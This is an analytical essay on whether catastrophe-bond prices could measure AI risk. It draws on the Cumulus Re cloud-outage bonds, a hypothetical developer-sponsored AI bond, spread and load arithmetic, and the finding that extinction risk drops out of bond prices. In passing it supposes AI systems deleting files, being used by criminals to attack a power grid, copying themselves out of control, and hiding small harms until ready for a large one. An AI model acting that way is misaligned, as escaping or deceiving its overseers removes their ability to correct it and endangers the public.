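Investors have accepted a parametric trigger for at least one kind of technology failure, cloud outages. The German reinsurer Hannover Re covers many cyber insurers whose customers rely on the same few cloud companies, so one long outage could bring claims from all of them. Since 2024 it has bought protection against this through a series of one-year bonds called Cumulus Re. The first raised $13.75 million, the second $20 million and the third, in March 2026, $35 million, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026).

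The first two bonds were designed to pay if specified services in certain US cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a provider runs together, were interrupted for more than 24 hours. According to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), the latest bond also covers major European regions and sorts the regions into three tiers, each with its own payout formula. Artemis understands that the waiting time has also changed.

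Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages, designed the trigger and modelled the risk. It is also the calculation agent, so it decides whether an outage qualifies. It runs its own monitoring system and by early 2025 had audited more than 2,600 past outages, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond* (2025). Investors therefore had a record of how often cloud services failed and for how long, and they did not have to rely on Amazon to report its own outages.

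Hannover Re sold the 2026 bond at 93% of its face value. An investor who paid $93 will receive $100 in April 2027 if no outage triggers the bond, a return of 7.5% over about 13 months. If the $7 gain includes ordinary interest, and safe debt yields 4% a year, investors are earning a spread of about 3% for the outage risk. If they receive the interest separately, the spread is closer to 7%. Neither Artemis nor Parametrix gives an expected loss, so outsiders cannot calculate the multiple of spread to expected loss.

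A large outage soon showed how much a payout depends on the terms. On 20 October 2025, problems at Amazon Web Services disrupted thousands of companies for almost 15 hours. Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025) gives a range of $38 million to $581 million for insured losses. Many cyber policies start to pay after 8 to 12 hours (Insurance Journal, 2025), but the outage was too short for Cumulus Re's 24-hour trigger, so the bond did not pay. The bond also requires a minimum severity, and Parametrix said in Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) that services had been completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours. Parametrix measured the outage for both the bond and its own ordinary parametric policies, and by 1 December it had paid customers who held those policies, as its *AWS Outage* (2025)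 reports.

Cumulus Re avoids arguments about causation because its trigger is the outage itself. It could pay after a fire, an engineer's mistake or an AI agent deleting the wrong files. That makes it quick to settle, but its price is a poor measure of AI risk. A bond on outages at OpenAI or Anthropic could work in much the same way, and its price would measure how reliable their services are. It would not pay if a model helped someone attack a power grid while the service stayed online.

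Parametric triggers may not be useful for much beyond outages. Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Artemis that outages were the only clear use she could see for them in cyber bonds. For malicious software or widespread data loss, the two sides have no agreed way to report what happened.

### One trigger and four disasters

Suppose a frontier developer sponsors a three-year, $100 million bond with the following terms. The bond pays in full if:

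- one incident during the three years causes at least $5 billion in insured losses worldwide, according to an independent loss-reporting firm;
- a panel of engineers finds that the incident probably would not have happened without one of the developer's models; and
- the US government has not attributed the incident to a foreign state or an act of war.

If losses pass $5 billion, the money stays in escrow while a panel of engineers investigates. Investors get their money back unless the panel finds the model responsible within 18 months. Misuse counts, so the panel can find the model responsible whether it disobeyed its instructions or followed a criminal's. The contract combines a neutral measure of losses with Reti and Weil's escrow, but uses the panel instead of a court to save time.

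Suppose criminals direct an AI agent to shut down a regional power grid, and the week-long blackout causes $20 billion in insured losses. The bond would probably pay if the agent ran on the developer's servers, because the developer's logs should show the commands it sent. It would not pay if the criminals used another company's model. If they stole the developer's model and ran it on their own computers, the bond could pay in theory, but the panel might never see the logs it needed. The bond would also pay nothing if the US government blamed a foreign government, which is a serious possibility after an attack on a grid.

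**An engineered pathogen made with a model's help.** This could be the worst disaster of the four, but the bond would probably not pay. The insured losses might build up over years and fall largely on life and health policies, which firms that count property losses may not track. The panel would have 18 months to find the person responsible, recover their conversations with the model and decide whether they could have succeeded without it. Five years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagreed about its origin. The World Bank's pandemic bonds avoided this problem because their payouts depended on case and death counts, regardless of where the virus came from.

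**A faulty model update that harms thousands of firms.** The cause would be fairly easy to establish, because customers' systems would start failing soon after the update, but the loss might be too small to trigger the bond. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix estimated the insured losses at $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Actuarial Review. An AI failure would have to be roughly five to nine times as costly to reach the bond's threshold. The developer could lower the threshold to $1 billion, but then the price would depend more on the risk of ordinary software faults.

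If a model copied itself out but did no damage, the bond would pay nothing because there would be no insured loss. The escape would still be an alarming sign that the developer could lose control of a more dangerous model later. If the bond traded, its price might fall as investors reconsidered the chance of a future disaster. A bond with a parametric trigger based on the escape itself would pay, but it would have to send the money somewhere else, or the developer would receive $100 million for losing control of its model.

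The made-up probabilities below illustrate what this bond's price would measure if investors agreed on them. The chance of payment allows for all the ways a real disaster might fail to meet the bond's terms.

| Event | Chance per year | Chance the bond then pays | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | 1% | 30% | 0.300% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
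| Faulty model update | 2% | 10% | 0.200% |
| Harmless escape | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | **0.525%** |

In this example, the chance of at least one of the three damaging events is about 3.5% a year, but the bond's expected loss is about 0.5%. An official who took the expected loss as the chance of an AI disaster would underestimate that chance by a factor of almost seven, even if investors were perfectly informed and wanted no reward for risk. More than half of the expected loss would come from attacks on power grids, and only about a twentieth from pathogens.

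The price could also move for reasons unrelated to the danger. If the US government became quicker to blame foreign states, the chance of a payout after a grid attack might fall from 30% to 10%. The bond's expected loss would then drop from 0.525% to 0.325%, even though the danger to the grid had not changed. If the chance of an engineered pathogen doubled instead, the expected loss would rise only from 0.525% to 0.55%, which hardly anyone watching the bond would notice.

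## From a spread to a probability

The AI bond in the last example had an expected loss of 0.525% because the example supplied one. An official watching a real bond would see only the spread and would have to work backwards:

spread = expected loss + load

expected loss = spread ÷ multiple

Nobody can observe the load or the multiple directly, so the official would have to assume one of them. Suppose an AI bond that pays all or nothing trades at a spread of 12%. The implied risk depends heavily on the assumed multiple:

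| Multiple | Expected loss per year | One payout about every | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 17 years | 6 points |
| 5 | 2.4% | 42 years | 9.6 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 83 years | 10.8 points |

All three multiples are realistic. According to Artemis, the average multiple on new bonds was 2.05 in the third quarter of 2021 and 6.87 in the third quarter of 2023, and individual bonds with small expected losses have had multiples above ten. Even if the official considered only the two averages, a 12% spread could mean an expected loss anywhere from 1.7% to 5.9%.

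The risk-neutral probability is easier to get. Sester and Xu (2025), in *Deep Learning CAT Bond Valuation*, give the standard formula for a bond that pays no coupons and returns either its full face value or nothing:

price of the catastrophe bond = (1 − q) × price of a safe bond with the same maturity

Here q is the risk-neutral probability of a payout. Hannover Re sold its 2026 cloud outage bond at 93% of face value. If that discount includes ordinary interest and safe debt yields 4%, a safe bond with the same 13-month term would sell for about 95.8% of face value, so q is about 3%.

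The real probability is probably lower than q, but the price doesn't show how much lower. Traders can value a stock option without knowing the real probabilities, because they can reproduce its payoff by buying and selling the stock. Nobody can reproduce a catastrophe bond's payoff this way, because hurricanes and AI accidents aren't traded. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* (Karimi and Shokrollahi, 2026) therefore treats no single risk adjustment as correct and reports a range of values.

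### What the load pays for

Part of the load is a reward for bearing risk. Losing 1% of its money on Florida hurricane bonds would barely affect a pension fund, so it shouldn't need much reward for holding them. But Tomunen (2021) notes that specialised managers hold most catastrophe bonds and may set the price. One hurricane could cost such a manager money on dozens of bonds at once. The manager might accept a fairly low spread on an AI bond because AI accidents are unrelated to the weather. It would want a much higher spread if it thought an AI disaster would also bring down financial markets.

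Investors also charge for uncertainty about the expected loss, although uncertainty alone does not justify a higher spread. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of losing everything is equally likely to be 1% or 3% faces a 2% chance overall, the same as someone who is sure it is 2%. A higher spread is justified when one modelling error would affect many bonds in a portfolio, or when the sponsor may know which figure is right, and both could easily be true of AI bonds.

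Bantwal and Kunreuther's *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?* (2000) asked why catastrophe bonds paid more than corporate bonds of similar risk, even though catastrophe losses had little to do with the economy. Its suggested explanations included investors' dislike of odds they can't work out, their tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, and the cost of learning about an unfamiliar product. A fund manager considering the first AI bond would have all of these reasons to hesitate.

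Tying up capital costs money too. A reinsurer can use the same $100 million to back several contracts, because it doesn't expect them all to pay out in one year, while a catastrophe bond needs $100 million of collateral for every $100 million of cover. Suppose a fund has to earn an average of 9% a year to keep its clients, and the collateral yields 4%. The fund then needs a spread five percentage points above the expected loss, however safe the bond is. If the expected loss is 2%, it will ask for a spread of 7%, a multiple of 3.5. If the expected loss is a tenth of that, 0.2%, it will ask for 5.2%, which is only about a quarter less and is a multiple of 26.

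Real bonds show the same pattern. The lowest expected loss Artemis reports for the second quarter of 2026 is 0.13%, on a class of notes from Buttonwood Re, which covers Florida storms. The lowest spread on any bond that quarter was 1.95%, so the Buttonwood notes must have paid a spread of at least 15 times their expected loss. If an AI disaster were that unlikely, almost the whole spread would be load, and the price would be little help in estimating the probability.

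An investor who may need to sell early will also want compensation if buyers are scarce. Herrmann and Hibbeln (2020), in *Trading and Liquidity in the Catastrophe Bond Market*, analysed 9,393 trades between 2015 and 2019, or about seven per working day for the entire market. Trading was thinner during the hurricane season.

The rest of the load depends on how much capital investors want to put into catastrophe risk at the time. Froot's *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (2001) examined why insurers bought so little protection against the largest disasters and why that protection cost so much more than the expected loss. Froot considered eight possible explanations and found two most convincing, a shortage of capital and the market power of reinsurers, neither of which depends on how often hurricanes strike.

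These parts of the load overlap, and nobody can use one bond's price to measure each part separately. Researchers have instead compared many bonds to see which features go with a high spread.

### What the pricing studies found

Lane's *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions* (2000) separated how often a bond loses money from how much it loses when it does. As Braun (2012) recounts in *Determinants of the cat bond spread at issuance*, Lane fitted a power function to a small sample of bonds from 1999:

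load = c × (chance of any loss)^α × (average share lost if there is a loss)^β

The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by the average share lost. The formula can assign different loads to two bonds with the same expected loss. Lane's estimates were roughly 0.55 for c, 0.5 for α and 0.6 for β. With these values, a bond with a 20% chance of losing a tenth of its principal carries a load of 6.2 points, and a bond with a 2% chance of losing all of it carries 7.8 points, although both have an expected loss of 2%.

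The value of α matters more for AI. Because it is about a half, the load shrinks much more slowly than the chance of a loss. For bonds that pay all or nothing, the formula gives:

| Chance of loss per year | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 5 |
| 0.2% | 2.7% | 13 |
| 0.02% | 0.8% | 40 |

Dividing the spread in the bottom row by five, the multiple for ordinary bonds, would put the risk at 0.16%, eight times too high. The formula describes a small sample of bonds from a single year, which is too limited a basis for pricing an AI bond. Still, a multiple taken from common disasters will probably overstate the chance of rare ones.

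Later studies had far more data. *Pricing in the Primary Market for Cat Bonds* (Braun, 2016) used 466 tranches (the separately sold classes of a bond), nearly all those issued between June 1997 and December 2012. Expected loss influenced the spread most. The territory covered, the sponsor, the general price of reinsurance and the spread on corporate bonds with a similar credit rating also had a major effect.

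Bonds covering the United States tend to pay investors more, because investors already own so much American risk. Well-established sponsors tend to pay less. In the 2012 version of the study, the size of the bond, its maturity, its trigger and the type of disaster made no clear difference. A later thesis, *Pricing in the Primary Market for CAT bonds*, extended the data to March 2020, for a total of 1,087 tranches, and found that much the same factors mattered, along with the bond's credit rating.

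If the only AI bonds came from one or two developers, nobody could tell whether their prices were unusual, so it would be risky to read much into the first few. In the 2012 version of his paper, Braun removed 13 of 369 bonds because they fitted the pattern very badly, and ten of the 13 came from a single Swiss Re programme. Braun could see that these were unusual because there were hundreds of other bonds to compare them with.

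In *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016) studied trading prices from 2002 to 2012 instead of prices at issue. They found that spreads on catastrophe bonds moved with spreads on corporate bonds, and more closely during the financial crisis. The crisis didn't change the risk of natural disasters, so at least some of that movement must have come from the load. They also found that bonds covering more regions or more kinds of disaster paid extra, which they attribute to complexity. They found no sign that investors charged for illiquidity, but they could measure it only crudely, from a bond's size and maturity.

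These studies show which influences matter, and Artemis' figures give a rough idea of how much. When Artemis sorts the bonds from the second quarter of 2026 into six groups by spread, the average multiple ranges only from 1.97 to 2.57. So differences in expected loss explain most of the gap in spread between the groups that quarter, though the multiples of individual bonds vary more than these averages. Across quarters, the average multiple has varied more than threefold since 2021. Expected loss made up about 21% of the average spread in the second quarter of 2023 and 44% three years later.

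### Cheaper cover for the same hazard

Catastrophe bonds became much cheaper for sponsors in 2025 and 2026. The average multiple on new bonds fell from 3.54 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.44 in the fourth. Comparing the second quarters of the two years, when sponsors issue the most, shows what happened to each part of the spread:

| New bonds | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread | 7.23% | 6.63% |
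| Average expected loss | 2.30% | 2.89% |
| Average load | 4.93 points | 3.74 points |
| Average multiple | 3.14 | 2.29 |

According to the models, the new bonds were about a quarter riskier than the old ones. An official who applied the 2025 multiple a year later would have concluded that they were slightly safer, because dividing 6.63% by 3.14 gives 2.1%.

Spreads fell mainly because investors had a lot of money to put into cat bonds and competed to buy them. Willard (2026), in *Despite softening spreads, cat bond risk premium remains among widest available*, attributes the fall to record inflows of capital. Some of the money had been earned on the bonds themselves. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market expected total return just 6% for 2026* (2026) reports that investors had earned double-digit returns for three years running, helped by low losses, and that in November 2025 funds had more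 cash than they could easily invest.

A run of luck can therefore make a risk look smaller even though the hazard hasn't changed. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts average insured losses from natural disasters at $171 billion a year and describes a below-average year as a favourable draw. After several years without a payout on AI bonds, investors would have more money and more confidence, and spreads might fall even as developers released more dangerous models.

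Some of the change could reflect differences in terms between the bonds issued in 2025 and those issued in 2026. Insurance Insider's *Bond sponsors adding soft-market features while spreads hold up* describes sponsors adding features that investors tend to accept when money is plentiful, such as notes that cover the third disaster in a period. Prices of bonds already on the market are less affected by this problem. Artemis' *Cat bonds not as soft as a quarter ago* (2026) reports figures from the consultancy Lane Financial showing that the average spread on outstanding natural-disaster bonds rose from 5.14% to 5.98% in the first three months of 2026, while their expected loss rose only from 2.39% to 2.45%. Artemis suggests the time of year as one cause. Another may be that investors wanted a higher return on all their investments because of war and volatile markets.

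Spreads soon started falling again. By the end of October they were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*), and they fell further in November.

Some of these movements reflect changes in the hazard. Spreads fell by 9.5% in September 2026 because of the hurricane season's effect on the market (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*). A Florida bond becomes safer for a while once most of the season has passed. Herrmann et al. (2021) warn that ignoring this seasonal pattern can distort studies of trading prices. Anyone comparing an AI bond with the rest of the market would have to remove the pattern first, or the AI bond would seem to become relatively riskier every autumn.

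### Who calculates the expected loss

A modelling firm calculates a bond's expected loss before the sale. It runs simulated storms over a database of insured buildings, estimates the damage to each building based on its age and construction, and then applies the terms of the insurance policies and the bond's trigger.

Investors see the modelling firm's estimate of expected loss before they bid. When a regression finds that expected loss is the best predictor of the spread, this partly reflects buyers and sellers using the same estimate. If the estimate is 2% and investors want a multiple of three, the spread is 6%. If the firm changes an assumption about roofs and the estimate rises to 3%, the spread rises to 9%, even though hurricanes are no more likely. An official who divided the 9% by three would recover the firm's estimate and might mistake it for investors' own estimate of the risk.

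Investors don't always accept a model's estimate of expected loss. Gürtler and colleagues found that spreads on hurricane bonds rose after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 mainly because investors demanded a higher multiple of the modelled expected loss. They interpret this as distrust of the models. That seems likely, but it can't be confirmed from the spread alone. Suppose the modelled expected loss is 2% and the spread rises from 6% to 8%. Investors may now believe the true expected loss is about 2.7% and still want a multiple of three, or they may believe the 2% and want a multiple of four because Katrina cost them money.

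AI has no accepted model to produce the first figure. A developer could still hire a firm to estimate it, and investors would probably base their price on that estimate. If the firm estimated the risk at 2% and the bond sold at a spread of 12%, a newspaper might report that investors put the risk at 2% and charged six times that to bear it, even though the 2% came from the firm.

Selling the bond without an official estimate would avoid this repetition. The spread would have to depend on investors' own beliefs, which is the strongest reason to expect an AI bond to reveal something new. But the load would also be harder to guess. One investor might ask for a 12% spread because it believed the expected loss was 6% and wanted double that, while another might ask for the same spread because it believed the expected loss was 1.2% and wanted ten times that to take on such an unfamiliar risk.

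The bank arranging the sale could reduce this problem by asking each bidder for its own estimate of the expected loss and publishing the range. Some bidders would exaggerate the risk to justify a higher spread, so the estimates would not be fully reliable. But if most bidders estimated 1% to 2% and still wanted a spread of 12%, an official would at least know that the spread was mostly load.

### Safer ways to use the price

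Even without knowing the load, an official can treat the spread as a rough upper limit on the annual loss that buyers expect. An investor who expected to lose more than 12% of its money a year would not normally accept a spread of 12%, so the buyers presumably expect to lose less. The limit doesn't apply to the estimates of people who thought the bond was too dangerous to buy, and it covers only disasters that meet the terms of the trigger.

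Changes in one bond's spread are more useful than its level. The sponsor, the trigger and the legal terms stay the same, so they can't explain the change. Suppose an AI bond's spread rises from 12% to 15% after its sponsor releases a new model. Over the same period, spreads on comparable bonds rise from 6% to 6.6%, so some of the increase probably comes from the wider market. There are two simple ways to remove that part, and they give different answers:

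- If a tighter market raises every spread by the same proportion, here 10%, it would have taken the AI bond to 13.2%. The remaining rise to 15% would mean that investors think the expected loss is about 14% higher than before.
- If a tighter market adds the same number of points to every spread, here 0.6, the remaining 2.4 points would all be extra expected loss. If investors had started at 2.4%, their estimate would have doubled.

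In both cases the perceived risk has gone up, and an official could reasonably ask the developer what happened. Neither calculation considers that the new model may have made investors more uncertain rather than more pessimistic, which would raise the load instead of the perceived risk. The size of the increase is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The comparison works only if people traded the bond both before and after the news, because a dealer's estimate may not reflect anyone's willingness to buy. The comparison bonds should cover a risk that doesn't vary by season, which makes earthquake bonds a better choice than hurricane bonds. If the developer's coupon changes with a safety grade, as Reti and Weil propose, the official has to work out the spread from the price and the coupon together. A short interval also helps, since the supply of capital changes little in two days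 but can change a great deal in a year. If a court ruling or a new insurance exclusion alters the chance of a payout during that interval, the spread may change even though AI systems behave as they did before.

Officials could also compare bonds from two developers. Suppose both bonds are sold in the same week, with the same loss threshold, investigating panel, exclusions, size and maturity, but one pays 12% and the other 8%. If investors apply the same multiple to both, they think the first bond's expected loss is 1.5 times the second's. If they add the same load to both, say six points, the expected losses are 6% and 2%, so the first is three times the second. Investors would consider the first bond riskier on either assumption.

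The first developer isn't necessarily more careless, because a company whose models run in ten times as many hospitals and banks has more opportunities to cause a $5 billion loss, even if each of its systems is safer. A regulator comparing safety practices would have to adjust for how widely customers use each company's models and for what purposes. The sponsors' reputations could also matter. Braun found that established sponsors pay less, so a developer selling its third bond might get a better price than a newcomer with the same risk.

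A single developer could avoid most of these differences by selling two bonds on the same day that differ in just one term. For example, the first could exclude attacks by foreign states and the second could cover them. The second bond would expose investors to every loss covered by the first, plus losses from state attacks, so they should want a higher spread for it. If the spreads were 8% and 11%, the three extra points would be the price of covering state attacks. Part of that price would be extra load, so the expected loss from such attacks would probably be less than 3% a year.

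## Disasters that also strike the investors, from market crashes to extinction

Part of the load on a catastrophe bond depends on how badly investors will need money when the disaster happens. A dollar is worth more to a pension fund that has just lost a third of its assets than to one having a good year, and it is worth nothing to anybody if everyone is dead. The price of an investment therefore weights each possible outcome twice, by its probability and by how much investors would value money in it:

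price = sum over all outcomes of (probability × value of a dollar × dollars paid)

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write this as V = E[M × Y], where Y is the payment, M is the value of a dollar and E is the average over all outcomes.

Take a one-year bond that pays all or nothing. Let p be the chance that a disaster triggers it, r the interest rate on safe debt, and k the value of a dollar after the disaster compared with its value in an ordinary year. If the bond and safe debt are equally attractive, then

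spread = (1 + r) × k × p / (1 − p)

With a safe return of 4%, four disasters that each have a 1% chance of happening would lead to very different spreads. The values of k are illustrative, except for extinction, where k has to be zero:

| Disaster | Value of a dollar afterwards (k) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 | 1.05% |
| AI accident that crashes the stock market | 2 | 2.1% |
| Collapse in which money buys very little | 0.1 | 0.1% |
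| Human extinction | 0 | 0% |

An official who ignored k would think the stock market crash was twice as likely as it is, and would not see the extinction risk at all.

### When technology shares fall too

Hurricanes barely move financial markets. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) says that financial markets also have largely no effect on catastrophe bonds, and that the prices of most of these bonds stayed almost unchanged through the 2008 financial crisis. Gürtler and colleagues found, however, that spreads followed corporate bonds more closely during the crisis. The Chicago Fed gives a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area as an example of an exception, because it could trigger many bonds and sink share prices on the same day.

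A serious AI disaster could resemble that earthquake. Reti and Weil expect that a disaster that triggered a bond would also make AI shares fall sharply, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their shares lost value. Most large investors own a lot of these shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. They say these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the investment. A disaster that led governments to restrict AI could put those profits in doubt.

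The damage could spread well beyond technology companies. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Even an insurer that covered no AI risk would lose money on its investments.

The effect on a bond's spread depends on how much wealth investors would lose. In a common formula for risk aversion, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's wealth, so someone who loses half their money values an extra dollar four times as much. (This is a relative risk aversion of 2, which Andrews and Farboodi use in their estimates.) If an AI disaster cost investors 30% of their wealth, k would be about 2, and a 1% risk would require a spread of 2.1%. If it cost them half, the spread would be 4.2%.

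This adjustment would be much smaller for smaller disasters. A $5 billion insured loss might hardly affect the stock market, so k would be close to 1 for a bond triggered at that level. A bond triggered only at $500 billion could easily have a k of 2 or more. If an official applied the same multiple to both, the larger disaster would look too likely compared with the smaller one.

### Who sells the hedge

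Reti and Weil suggest that investors in AI catastrophe bonds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. If a disaster struck, the profit on the bet would offset the loss on the bond. This would help an individual fund, but whoever took the other side of the bet would lose money.

Suppose a fund puts $100 million into an AI bond with a 1% chance of paying out, and wants a contract that replaces all its money if that happens. The seller would have to pay during a market crash, when its own investments had also fallen. If money is worth twice as much to the seller in a crash, it will charge about $2.1 million for the year. This equals the 2.1% spread the fund would have asked for without a hedge. The fund could now hold the bond safely, but it would still need that spread to pay for the protection.

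Betting directly against the shares could cost even more. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price falls. To gain $100 million from a 40% fall, the fund would have to sell $250 million of shares short. If technology shares return five percentage points a year more than safe debt on average, including crash years, this position would lose $12.5 million in an average year. That is 12.5% of the money in the bond, about as much as the 10% to 14% coupon that Reti and Weil propose. The fund would also be paying for protection it might not want, against crashes unrelated to AI accidents.

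The hedge could fail in other ways. A disaster at one developer might send customers to its competitors and push their shares up, so the fund would lose on both the bond and its bet against those shares. Shares might also double before the disaster, and the fund might run out of money to keep its position open.

The idea works best for funds that already bet against technology shares because they think the prices are too high. These funds would have spare cash in a crash, so an AI bond would suit them better than a pension fund, and they might accept a spread close to the expected loss. If there were enough of them, the market price would need less adjustment. But for every share sold short, another investor owns one more. Investors as a whole still own all the technology companies, so hedging can only move the risk to those who mind it less.

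### Collateral in a crash

A catastrophe bond is supposed to be safe from a financial crisis because its collateral sits in a separate company. This protection failed for four bonds when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* lists them as Ajax Re, Carillon, Newton Re and Willow Re, with about $585 million of affected notes in total.

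At the time, many bonds used a total return swap. The special purpose vehicle bought securities with investors' money and passed the income to a bank, which in return paid a steady interest rate and promised to make up any fall in the securities' value. This made the quality of the securities seem less important. Insurance Times reported that, to many people's surprise, some of the money had gone into debt related to subprime mortgages. When Lehman failed, its promise became worthless just as the securities were losing value.

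NAIC's *A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, a report by the US insurance regulators' association, gives further reasons for the losses. The collateral became hard to sell, too much of it was in similar assets, and some of it matured at the wrong time. The contracts did not require Lehman to add collateral as the existing collateral lost value. All four bonds eventually defaulted, although no insured disaster had triggered them. When Newton Re matured in January 2011, some holders accepted the remaining securities in place of full repayment, according to Artemis' *Lehman linked catastrophe bond Newton Re Ltd. defaults on final payment*.

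The damage reached sponsors with no connection to Lehman, because nobody issued a new catastrophe bond between September 2008 and January 2009. Issuers then changed the design of the bonds. Artemis found no major public deal after 2009 that used a total return swap, and money market funds that hold only US government debt became the usual collateral.

An AI bond with this newer design would be much safer than the Lehman bonds, but sponsors would have to avoid holding the collateral in bonds issued by technology companies, for example, or relying on a bank that had lent heavily to build data centres. In 2008 the investors bore the loss, because no storm had triggered their bonds. If an AI disaster triggered a bond and also damaged its collateral, the shortfall would fall on the sponsor and the victims, because investors would already have lost their claim to the money.

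### When money stops working

In a worse disaster, the value of a dollar could fall instead of rising. Suppose AI-run attacks disabled banks, power and communications across several countries for a year. People would badly need food and medicine, but shops might not accept dollars, and people might be unable to prove their bank balances. An investor who had put $1 million in government debt might be no better off than one who had bought an AI catastrophe bond with it.

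The bond might not pay out in such a disaster, because its trigger might depend on a firm that adds up insurance claims, and perhaps on a panel of engineers and a working court. Even if they all did their jobs, the $100 million the sponsor received might buy very little.

The risk of a collapse would affect the spread only to the extent that investors expected money to remain useful or recover its value afterward. If they expected a dollar after a collapse to be worth a tenth of its usual value to them, a 1% chance of collapse would add about 0.1 percentage points to the spread. Investors might also disagree about this value, and the price would not show whether the spread was low because they thought a collapse was unlikely or because they saw no point in being paid for the risk.

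This makes the bond's price hard to compare across disasters of different sizes. Up to a point, investors demand a higher return per percentage point of risk for worse disasters, because they would need the lost money more. For disasters more severe than that, they demand less, because the money would no longer help them.

### Why extinction drops out

Extinction is the most extreme case. Suppose an investor who wants no reward for bearing risk has $100 and can buy either safe debt paying 4% or a one-year AI bond. Let x be the chance that humanity dies out during the year. If humanity survives, there is a 1% chance that a smaller disaster triggers the bond and the investor loses everything.

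The safe debt pays $104 if humanity survives. If it doesn't, the investor isn't there to spend the money, so the debt is worth nothing. On average it is worth

(1 − x) × 104

The bond pays $104 plus the spread s (in dollars) if humanity survives and no smaller disaster triggers the bond. On average it is worth

(1 − x) × 0.99 × (104 + s)

The investor is indifferent when the two are equal. Both contain the factor (1 − x), so it cancels:

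0.99 × (104 + s) = 104

s = 104 / 0.99 − 104 = 1.05

The investor asks for a spread of about 1.05%, whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10%. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that if two investments pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which money still has value. This holds whether or not investors dislike risk.

The derivation keeps the safe return fixed at 4%, but a real fear of extinction might change that return. If people thought they had a 10% chance of dying within the year, they would want to spend more and lend less. Suppose safe debt had to pay 15.6% to make up for the risk (104 divided by 0.9 is about 115.6). The AI bond's spread would then rise only from 1.05% to 1.17%. Almost all the effect would be on the safe interest rate, which every other investment shares.

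It wouldn't help to rewrite the trigger so that the bond lost its principal only if humanity died out. The bond would repay anyone alive to collect, so investors would treat it as safe debt and accept a spread of zero. A developer could then advertise free insurance against extinction that would never pay anyone.

The spread could even fall as AI became more dangerous. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster this year and people are sure to survive it. A risk-neutral investor would ask for a spread of about 2.1%. Now suppose new models make half of those disasters fatal to everyone, while the total chance stays at 2%. The investor would then ask for only about 1.1%, and an official watching the bond might conclude that the developer had become safer.

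A catastrophe bond's price would reflect only the period in which investors still wanted money. Investors would still react to a slow extinction if they expected to survive some of the damage. A pathogen that spread for a year, for example, would trigger some bonds during that period, and the price of a traded bond might fall before any payout. A sudden loss of control over AI systems would leave no such period.

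### Guessing from smaller disasters

If a bond's price can measure only the risk of survivable disasters, an official might try to infer the chance of extinction from that risk by assuming a ratio between the two. For example, if an AI bond implies a 2% yearly chance of a survivable disaster, and the official assumes one extinction for every 100 such disasters, the estimated chance of extinction is 0.02% a year.

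Weil, who co-wrote the proposal for AI bonds, has suggested a similar approach for the courts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes it as punitive damages for harms correlated with uninsurable risks. If an AI system did $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion to what the developer owed. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster that could bankrupt it or leave no court to collect the money.

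Trout, who later led the report on insuring AI agents, doubts that this would work. Such damages might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, and small harms that go along with the large ones might be hard to find. Courts would also improvise their estimates, which would vary widely, and developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

An official using bond prices would have the same difficulty with the ratio, and would also have to remove the load. Depending on the multiple, a 12% spread could mean a 1.2% to 6% annual chance of a survivable disaster. If the ratio could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a thousand, the chance of extinction is between 0.0012% and 0.6% a year. The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, mostly because of uncertainty about the ratio, which bond prices don't measure.

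The ratio would probably change too. A disaster that killed thousands might lead governments to impose strict controls, which would make a larger disaster less likely. A highly capable AI system might also avoid causing small disasters until it was ready to cause a large one. The price of a bond triggered by criminals' attacks on power grids would be a poor measure of the risk from AI systems that act against everybody's wishes.

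A court would at least have a particular incident to examine. If a model had copied itself to outside computers, experts could ask how close it came to being impossible to stop. A bond that paid after such an escape would therefore be a better basis for this kind of inference than one that paid after a costly software fault. Even then, its price would supply only the chance of an escape, and somebody would have to estimate what might follow. (It is less of a leap to estimate the chance of a larger disaster that people survive, because investors would still want their money afterwards.)

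### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The other bettor pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

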